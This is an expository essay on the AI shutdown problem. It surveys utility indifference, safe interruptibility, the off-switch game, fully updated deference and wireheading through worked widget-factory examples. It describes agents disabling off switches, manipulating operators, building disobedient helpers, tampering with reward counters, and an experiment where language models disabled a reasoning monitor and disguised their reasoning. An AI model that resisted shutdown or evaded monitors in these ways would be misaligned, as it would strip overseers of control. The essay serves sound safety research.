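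Byrnes thanked the commenter and promised to reword the essay, but he still read informal discussions by Yudkowsky and Soares as predicting that powerful systems will care only about the distant future. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later account by MIRI authors, partly supports this reading. It claims that an AI will want to make its own shutdown less likely "whatever goals the AI has", because shutdown reduces the odds of achieving them. This reasoning holds for goals that the agent has yet to achieve, such as making widgets, but not for the goal of leaving a button alone.

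The published mathematics doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Soares and colleagues let their utility functions score the agent's actions, and still found that an agent has an incentive to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if shutting down is worth too little to it. Including conduct in the domain allows designers to penalise interference, but they must still find a function that penalises all of it heavily enough.

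## Utility indifference

Utility indifference makes shutdown worth as much to the agent as carrying on, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. A penalty for interfering leaves the gain in place and is meant to outweigh it. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They expect an agent with such a penalty to keep searching for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover.

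### The detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. Before turning against people, a capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would gain nothing from those steps, and a plan without them would be simpler and less likely to fail. The AI might still turn against people, but it would probably leave the detonator alone.

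Armstrong's method requires access to the AI's utility function u, but nobody has to understand it. Let a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, set off the explosives if its result is 1 and not if its result is 0. Among all the worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, let U₁ be the average utility of those with result 1, and U₀ the average utility of those with result 0. Worlds with result 0 keep their old utility. Each world with result 1 gets a new one:

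v(world) = u(world) − U₁ + U₀

The new average for result 1 is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as for result 0. The agent is therefore indifferent to how likely each result is.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. With a₁ as the agent's first action, o as its observation and a₂ as its second action, they combine the utility function for normal work, U_N, with the one that favours shutting down, U_S:

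- If nobody presses the button: U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂)
- If someone presses it: U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁)

The correction term f is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

The first part of f compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Because f does not depend on the second action, an agent that sees the button pressed chooses that action to maximize U_S alone, so it shuts down.

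For a given first action, let p be the chance of a press, n the expected normal utility without a press, and s the expected shutdown utility after one. The correction is then n − s, and the expected utility of the action is

(1 − p) × n + p × (s + n − s) = n

The chance of a press has dropped out, so the agent won't give up any normal utility to change it.

In the widget example, U_N is the number of widgets, and U_S is 0 if the agent shuts down when told to. The agent can also press the button itself, or spend 0.01 widgets on a repair that keeps the button working.

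| First action | Widgets if the run continues | Correction | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disable | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Press | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The agent no longer disables the button, because doing so only wastes material. A fixed value for being off would prevent this less reliably, because it is the same whatever the agent did before shutdown.

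Pressing the button scores the same as leaving it alone, so the agent has no reason to seek shutdown or to refrain. The figure for Press assumes that the agent's press occasionally fails and the run then continues undisturbed. If pressing always worked, there would be no runs without a successful press to average over, and the correction would be undefined because it would amount to dividing zero by zero. Armstrong saw the same difficulty, and it is one reason he preferred a quantum measurement, whose probabilities the agent can't shift to 0 or 1.

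### A score that depends on expectations

The formula is written as a utility function over action-observation histories, but its correction term depends on the agent's own expectations. Suppose the agent leaves the button alone, the operators press it, and the agent shuts down without making any widgets. The utility of this history is 2 if the agent expected to make 2 widgets if the button were not pressed, and 3 if better machinery led it to expect 3. None of the domains considered so far includes these expectations, unless the state happens to record them.

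This dependence keeps the compensation right as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent could start out indifferent and then win the lottery, which would give it more to lose from shutdown. Over a longer run, the correction must therefore be right after every possible partial history.

The expectations must also come from the agent's model of the world, not the designers', even where the agent's model is wrong (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*). Suppose the agent expects 2 widgets from an undisturbed run, but the designers expect only 1 and base the correction on that. Leave is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, and Disable is worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.7, so the agent disables the button.

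### No reason to keep the button working

The agent won't give up even 0.01 widgets to repair the button, because it places no value on a working button. It is equally indifferent to whether the machines it builds respond to the button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. This agent would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, however heavily U_S penalizes it for machinery that keeps running.

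In the factory, suppose the agent can build a helper that obeys the button or one that ignores it, and building the obedient one means making 0.01 fewer widgets. The shutdown utility U_S is −100 if a helper keeps running after a press. With the disobedient helper, the correction is 2 − (−100) = 102, which leaves the agent with 2 after a press. With the obedient helper it gets 1.99, so it prefers the disobedient one. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference article on these proposals, attributes this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, because anything that makes shutdown go worse also raises the correction.

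The failure is hard to remove because the property that makes the method work also causes it. Until it sees someone press the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press it. An agent with that belief has no reason to want an obedient helper. Soares and colleagues conclude that two of their demands conflict, since an agent that acts purely on U_N until someone presses the button can't give up anything to keep its successors obedient.

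### Betting on the button

The same false certainty leads the agent to take strange gambles. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which raises the expected normal utility without a press to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

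The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it ensures that the agent is off whenever the news is bad, and the correction then rewards the agent as if the news had been good. An agent that can't reach the button could commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that its operators press the button. If the operators tend to shut the agent down when it gets news it considers very good, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency. The agent is therefore indifferent to how likely a press is, but not to the circumstances in which it happens.

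Designers could instead base the compensation on what the agent expects at the moment of the press. After tails the agent expects no reward, so it gets no compensation, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on agents that learn what people want, finds that this version can leave the agent with a reason to avoid situations where someone might press the button.

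For instance, suppose the only button is beside a slow machine, where the agent would make 0.5 widgets if left running, and the operators always stop it there. The agent is sent to that machine with probability 0.4, and otherwise to a fast machine where it makes 2. Building a barrier would use up 0.2 widgets and reduce the probability of the slow machine to 0.1. The agent expects 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4 without the barrier and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.65 with it, so it builds the barrier. The paper suggests rewarding the agent at shutdown with what it would expect if it avoided shutdown. That removes the reason for the barrier, since the agent then expects 2 without it and 1.8 with it, but it also brings back the problem with the arm.

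Giving the two utilities fixed weights, such as 0.75 for normal work and 0.25 for shutdown, restores the agent's incentive to keep the button working but doesn't stop the agent from gambling. In an example from Arbital, an agent buys a lottery ticket, commits to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, examine a more promising repair, causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent imagines someone setting the button from outside, once to "pressed" and once to "not pressed", without changing anything that came before. It then adds the shutdown utility it expects in the first case to the normal utility it expects in the second. Since the imagined setting doesn't depend on the coin, the arm is useless to the agent. The agent also has to account for what its helper would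 do after a press.

| Choice | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 |
| Obedient helper | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Disobedient helper | 2 | −98 |

Arbital suggests that an agent reasoning this way could misjudge the world because it ignores real connections between the button and other events. Carey and Everitt object, more definitely, that neither method gives the agent a reason to keep people informed.

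In their counterexample, an operator wants the AI off half of the time and asks for shutdown exactly then. The AI can manipulate the operator, who may then fail to ask, and this manipulation also brings the AI extra reward in its normal work. Under both methods, the AI manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever request arrives. The operator gets an expected utility of −1/4, worse than the 0 from simply shutting the AI down. Indifference removes the AI's motive to influence the request, but the AI will still influence it as a side effect of actions that increase its reward.

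Carey and Everitt also work out when utility indifference succeeds. Among other conditions, the shutdown button must still work whatever the agent did beforehand, and the agent must leave people able to tell when they should press it while it does its normal work. These conditions assume much of what designers hoped the method would provide.

### Interrupting an agent that learns

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, and it earns 0. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers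 consider the outdoor work more important.

Orseau and Armstrong change how the interruption works and keep the reward function the same. Pressing the button temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as standing still, so that the agent seems to have chosen those actions itself. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

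Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all the actions a′ available in the next state s′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

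Suppose the widget agent repeats its run many times with γ = 1, and the operators can stop it by forcing it to do nothing. After Leave, the best next action is to make widgets, which is worth 2. Q-learning uses that value even when the operators force the agent to do nothing, so it learns values of 2 for Leave and 1.8 for Disable. These match the values from utility indifference, but Q-learning needs no correction term. Sarsa includes the forced actions in its average and learns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Leave and 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 for Disable, so its agent disables the button. Sarsa can learn the same values as Q-learning if it updates its estimates with the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

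An agent has to keep trying every action to learn, and interruptions that always worked could prevent this. In their proof, Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some presses fail, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. This makes interruption less reliable in practice. Under one of the schedules they analyse, about 7% of presses could still fail after a million steps.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result to any change between the action an agent chooses and the one it carries out. Q-learning ignores all such changes. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward account for them, so they can end up with policies that defeat the off switch. Standard Sarsa accounts for later changes but not for a change to its current action. These agents can all have the same reward function over the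 same domain, so the domain alone doesn't determine how a learning agent responds to interruption.

Ignoring interruptions has drawbacks too. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself. The method also relies on interruptions changing the agent's actions. If the operators cut the power instead, the agent enters an off state whatever it chooses, and Q-learning learns that state's low value as it would for any other state in the environment.

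Arbital objects that these agents are interruptible only because Q-learning has no way to represent being interrupted. A more general intelligence could work out, before anyone had ever pressed the button, that shutdown would interfere with its goals. The result is useful for training simple learners, but it gives little reason to expect that an agent that understands its situation will accept shutdown.

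### Changing the reward without a motive to interfere

Armstrong and O'Rourke generalise indifference to any event on which a reward depends. They describe a robot at a concert that first hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It loses 1 for asking for someone's identification, and 1 if a person discovers it made a mistake, which happens in 1% of cases. Later it gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to anyone else. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per person on average, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough.

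One solution is to make the reward for a drink depend on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Nothing the robot does can change this, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. But this doesn't suit an off switch, because people want their actual decision to control the agent, not the decision they would have made if the agent had behaved differently.

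Armstrong and O'Rourke also prove that giving an agent a constant reward whenever some event happens makes it act as if the event were impossible, provided the agent can't influence the event's probability. A fixed reward for being off therefore isn't enough in the factory, because the agent can make a press less likely by disabling the button.

For a planned switch from one reward function R to another, R′, they use a correction paid at the moment of the change:

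correction = best expected future reward under R − expected future reward under R′

This is the same exchange as in Soares and colleagues' formula. The agent pursues R until the switch and R′ afterwards, without preparing for the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the correction isn't stable, since the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, which gives the agent a small stake in R′ and should make the correction more stable.

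Holtman's 2020 design similarly adds a term to the utility function to cancel the expected effect of a change of goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that this design, like safe interruptibility, requires a state that excludes the agent itself and the signals that change its goal. Such a model can't represent an agent rewiring its own off switch, which is one of the behaviors designers most need to rule out.

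### Rewarding actions as if shutdown were optional

*Corrigibility Transformation* tries to remove this limitation by giving the agent an easy way to refuse. Each action now includes a choice between accepting and rejecting any shutdown or change of goal that people request through an approved channel. Rejecting is free, so an agent with the original goal has no reason to spend anything on disabling the button. The method then replaces the reward function with

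new reward = predicted return from the action if the agent rejects requests + δ if it accepts them

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, and its discount factor is 0, so it doesn't plan for later rewards. In the factory, leaving the button alone and accepting requests is worth 2 + δ, leaving it alone and rejecting them is worth 2, and disabling the button is worth at most 1.8 + δ. The agent leaves the button alone and accepts. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

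As with utility indifference, the score includes a prediction of what would have happened without shutdown, but the agent receives this score for every action, not only after someone presses the shutdown button. The paper also proves that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, a goal can leave it indifferent to people overriding an action partway through only if the goal ignores later rewards and scores just the present state and action. Even under this restriction, the score for the present action can contain a forecast of the whole future.

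Some of the old gaps remain. If blocking requests doesn't reduce the agent's utility, the agent is indifferent between blocking them and leaving them alone, so the paper advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel always reduces its utility. The basic version also gives the agent no reason to build obedient successors. An extended version adds a penalty for creating agents without the same property, large enough to outweigh any gain, but it needs a list of the actions that create such agents. Designers therefore have to list forbidden acts again, though only for a smaller class of them.

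The paper tested the method on a grid where the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile represented the approved shutdown channel and the other an unapproved one, and a button could disable each. Over 64 training runs, agents trained with the transformed reward accepted the approved shutdown about 90% of the time, close to the maximum. Agents trained in other ways, including some that earned a large reward for shutting down, accepted it less than 10% of the time.

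Another experiment gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions were to pass the tests and included the fact that the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in 92% of cases, as expected from a method that changes how an agent responds to correction but not what it is trying to do. Because the experiment changed only the instructions, it is evidence that models can follow such a goal when it is described to them, but not that training would instil one.

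## The off-switch game

Utility indifference can at best remove an agent's incentive to interfere with its off switch. Another approach gives the agent a reason to keep the switch working by making it uncertain about its reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to maximise a human's utility, which only the human knows.

The robot has some action in mind and moves first. It has three choices:

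- **Act:** carry out the action immediately, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the off switch.
- **Switch off:** shut itself down.
- **Defer:** announce the action and wait. The human then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

The action is worth U to the human, and having the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Both players receive the same payoff.

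### A reward that depends on an unknown fact

In the off-switch game, the reward depends on what the human wants as well as on what happens. We can write it as r(s, a, θ), where θ is a parameter that the human knows and the robot does not. The same action in the same state might be worth 2 under one value of θ and −2 under another, so two runs that look identical to the robot can have different rewards. Adding θ to the state as a hidden entry would give the same model.

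Uncertainty about θ changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot can learn more about θ. Otherwise, it does best to treat its reward as the average over the possible values. The off switch lets the robot learn because the human uses their knowledge of θ to decide whether to press it, so a press is evidence about the reward.

Suppose the widget agent isn't sure whether its operators still want the next two widgets. With probability 0.6 they do, and the widgets are worth 2. With probability 0.4 the customer has cancelled the order, and the wasted material makes the widgets worth −2. This time, disabling the button carries no penalty.

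| Choice | Widgets wanted (0.6) | Widgets not wanted (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The agent defers to the operators because they will stop it only if the widgets would do harm. Disabling the button would lower its expected reward by 0.8, and switching itself off would lower it by 1.2.

### When deferring is best

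Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead with an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative. The main theorem assumes the human is rational, approving the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switching the robot off. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

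The proof compares deferring with each alternative. Deferring to a rational human gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Compared with acting, the robot avoids every loss. Compared with switching off, it keeps every gain. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages:

Δ = min(Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0])

In the factory example, Δ is the smaller of 1.2 and 0.8. The result holds however confident the agent is, but the incentive shrinks as its confidence grows. If the agent is 99% sure that the operators want the widgets, Δ is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so it would act without asking if asking lowered the expected payoff by more than 0.02.

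The human's decision must also depend on U. Suppose the human lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever the action is worth. Deferring is then worth p × E[U], which lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so it can't exceed the better of the two. With p = 0.6, deferring in the factory is worth 0.24, less than the 0.4 from acting. The original widget agent models its operators this way, as stopping it with probability 0.4 whatever its widgets are worth, so it treats a press of the button as a random event unrelated to their worth.

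### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the operators judge correctly with probability q. Deferring earns 2 when they rightly approve and −2 when they wrongly approve, so its expected value is

0.6 × q × 2 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 2 = 2q − 0.8

Deferring is at least as good as acting only when q is at least 0.6, which is also the probability that the widgets are wanted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that favours acting defers only to people who are right at least as often as its own best guess. If it becomes 90% sure that the operators want the widgets, they must be right at least 90% of the time for it to defer.

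An agent that is certain of U defers only to people who never make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that robots shouldn't always defer. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any beliefs about U and lets the chance of a mistake depend on whether the action is good or bad. It models a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Deferring beats acting if the harm the human prevents by stopping bad actions exceeds the benefit lost by stopping good ones. Suppose the operators always stop unwanted widgets but also reject wanted ones half the time. They prevent an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and forgo an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6, so the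 agent still defers. If they reject wanted widgets 70% of the time, they forgo 0.84, and the agent acts without asking. The calculation assumes the agent has estimates of both error rates.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a probability of approval that rises smoothly with U, where a parameter β measures how noisy the human's choices are. For this model, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple rule. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers if and only if

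|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the robot defers as long as it expects the action to be worth between −2 and 2. If learning halves σ, the range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the shutdown problem by making it as uncertain as possible.

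Agrawal and colleagues also show that robots that would each defer alone may not defer when they are together. Suppose two robots with σ = 2 and β = 1 each expect their own action to be worth 1.5, so each would defer if the other were off. If doing both actions brings an extra benefit of 1, each robot expects to add 2.5 once the other acts, which is above the limit of 2, so both act without asking. This can't happen when the values of the actions just add up.

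### Learning from choices

In the original game, the robot's beliefs about U are given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier step in which the human sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of options, and the robot estimates the human's utility from them. The paper proves that when the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about that utility, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred.

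The human may also find two options incomparable, as when a factory owner cannot rank higher output against shorter shifts. A later paper by the same researchers, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), proves that a person forced to choose between such options will look irrational to the robot, because their answer may change each time they are asked. If the widget agent treats such answers as coin flips, q is 0.5 and deferring is worth only 0.2, so the agent acts without asking. To avoid this, the human must be able to answer that the options are incomparable, and the robot must then drop the Completeness axiom.

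Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over the task, so that no number of widgets could make up for ignoring one. This priority violates the Continuity axiom and makes obedience part of what the agent values, instead of something it infers from its uncertainty.

### Mistakes in the robot's own model

In the theorem, the robot's incentive depends on its own beliefs, so the result helps people only if those beliefs don't rule out the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows what can go wrong when they do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's reward by interacting with them.

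In its example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ and can advise the robot. But with probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so it ignores both the human's advice about θ and any instruction to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the robot has this error and θ is 1, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. The human can't make up for this with any strategy, because the most they can gain is 2.

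If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the human can secure an expected payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the places where such instructions take effect if it can. The paper therefore recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify and which the robot has no incentive to remove. This is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

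### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but the AI doesn't know which. The AI has code that works on only one version, but the person doesn't know which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

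| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only when they have version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs code for 1.0 immediately and asks only about code for 2.0, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and the person can infer from a question which code the AI has. The best joint plan therefore has the AI bypass the person half the time, even though they share a goal and the person is perfectly rational.

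If the AI could tell the person everything it had observed, it could always defer without loss. But giving people only some of the missing information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks a person who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, then under the best plan the AI asks about only one of its two types of code.

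### Listening without deferring

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if the user's answer always reflects what they want. But the assistant may mishear the answer, or the user may be lying or deceiving themselves. If the answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

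With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. The assistant would still be willing to hear the answer, since listening has no downside, but would book the hotel whatever the user said. An agent can therefore value information about people's preferences without letting them decide. Ignoring an unreliable refusal may be reasonable if the assistant's prior is sound, but an assistant with a strange prior would also ignore refusals that people meant. Neth points out that uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the right reward function, but that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

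An agent may also fail to value learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off on average if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real agents will meet these conditions. Designers may want agents to be cautious about risk or to use imprecise probabilities, and exact updating is often too hard to compute.

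This doubt has little force in the original game. An infallible human's decision gives the robot the better of U and 0 in every case, so even a very cautious robot loses nothing by deferring. It matters once the human can make mistakes. Suppose the widget agent is cautious about risk. It starts from the worst result, −2, and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability. If the operators are right 70% of the time, an ordinary agent values deferring at 0.6, but the cautious agent values it at

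−2 + 0.88² × 2 + 0.42² × 2 ≈ −0.10

where 0.88 is the chance of getting at least 0 and 0.42 the chance of getting 2. Switching off is worth 0, so the agent shuts itself down instead of asking. That does little harm in a widget factory, but if being off could lead to disaster, the same caution might count against leaving the switch to a fallible person.

Neth argues that it is hard to prove that real AI systems will defer, because the strong assumptions that make a proof possible may not hold for them, and weaker assumptions that cover more systems prove little.

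### Fully updated deference

Over a longer period, the robot can learn what the human wants, and once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with probability 1/3. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples.

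Suppose the AI assigns a value of 10 to a world full of the right item and 0 to one full of the wrong item. If people switch it off, it expects them to achieve a value of 6 on their own, because they know what they want but are less efficient than the AI.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pick red paperclips or yellow staples | 5 |
| Make half of each | 5 |
| Accept shutdown | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then make it | Nearly 10 |

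The AI accepts shutdown only if it can't disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this limit of their model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information. If the AI had other sources, it might disable the switch and learn from them first. Arbital adds that an AI that expects to learn more later already has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

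Making the AI's true goal impossible to discover doesn't make it more willing to accept shutdown. If people's behaviour reveals nothing about that goal, the AI has no reason to think their decisions will serve it better than its own. The AI averages over any uncertainty it can't resolve, so it acts like an agent with a fixed utility function.

How dangerous this is depends on the AI's final goal. If its prior includes people's true preferences and it learns from people correctly, that goal will match theirs. In the story, the prior includes only three kinds of office supplies, so the AI settles on one of them whatever else people care about.

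Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, argues in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten that an AI will remain uncertain enough to keep asking permission. A sensible prior never rules out people's true preferences, so the AI shouldn't become certain of a badly wrong goal. Until it is certain what people would decide, it has a reason to act cautiously and ask. It even has a reason to ask before continuing to observe, since people might object if, for instance, it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell adds that a small remaining error could be tolerable, because an AI that gave people 99.9% of the best achievable result would probably still do far better for them than they could alone.

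Yudkowsky replies that the AI will stop asking when more evidence is no longer worth getting, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the AI with an average goal far from human values. A perfect rule would make correction unnecessary, but the AI still wouldn't let people correct it.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether the AI could form a wrong model of human preferences that people can't correct. Russell is right that some incentive to defer remains while the AI is uncertain, but it can become very small. At 99% confidence, the widget agent gains only 0.02 by asking infallible operators, and it stops deferring if they make mistakes more than 1% of the time. Remaining uncertainty therefore protects people only if the AI loses almost nothing by asking and considers their judgement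 more reliable than its own.

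## Rewards read from observations, and tampering

So far, the widget agent's reward has depended directly on how many widgets it makes. In a real factory, some device has to count them, and the agent may be able to tamper with that device. Whether the agent gains by this depends on the reward function's input, which could be the agent's observations (including any reward signal), its own model of the world, or the true state of the factory.

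Suppose a counter displays the number of widgets. The agent can spend both working steps rewriting the counter to read 10, which leaves no time to make widgets. If the operators stop the agent first, the counter stays at 0.

| Plan | Expected reading | Expected widgets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, make widgets | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Disable the button, make widgets | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Leave the button, rewrite the counter | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0 |
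| Disable the button, rewrite the counter | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |

Rewriting the counter is worth 6 to an agent scored on the reading and nothing to one scored on widgets. It also gives the agent scored on the reading a stronger reason to stay on, because disabling the button now gains it 3 instead of 0.42. In the original factory, a value of 1.7 for being off was enough to keep the agent from disabling the button. Here the value would have to exceed 10, and the agent would then press the button itself.

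Designers can't feed the true state into a reward function, because every measurement passes through some sensor. They have to base the reward on either the agent's observations or its model of the world. An agent rewarded based on its model gains nothing by rewriting the widget counter, provided the model treats the counter and the widgets as separate. If the model equates the two, the agent predicts that setting the counter to 10 will produce 10 widgets, so it rewrites the counter anyway.

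### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to change what it observes. They consider four agents modelled on AIXI and argue that three of them would use the box:

- An agent that maximises a reward signal sets the signal to 1, its maximum.
- An agent with a goal defined by its observations shows itself whatever counts as success.
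- An agent that tries to predict its observations shows itself a sequence so regular that it never guesses wrong.

The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids using the box constantly because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it programmed itself.

The first agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. So the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, it only needs to be more than two-thirds sure, and it can become surer by exploring.

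Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate electrodes in their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a related result for agents that see only part of the state. Suppose one action always gives the maximum observed reward of 1, and honest work gives at most some lower amount, such as 0.8. If the first action is always available, choosing it gives at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 more reward at that step than honest work. The result holds for every discount factor below 1, including 0, so a short horizon does not remove the incentive to tamper when tampering takes a single step.

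Ring and Orseau then allow the world to alter the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. With the box, the original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its program survives. An agent that aims only to preserve its program would have the same utility function, so the two behave identically. The original agent's reward no longer depends on the designers' task, but it still depends on whether the agent is shut down.

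Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not fully prove it, and they assume the agent can falsify its reward while still seeing the dangers around it. An agent that had to blind itself to use the box might first try to make itself safe, for instance by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

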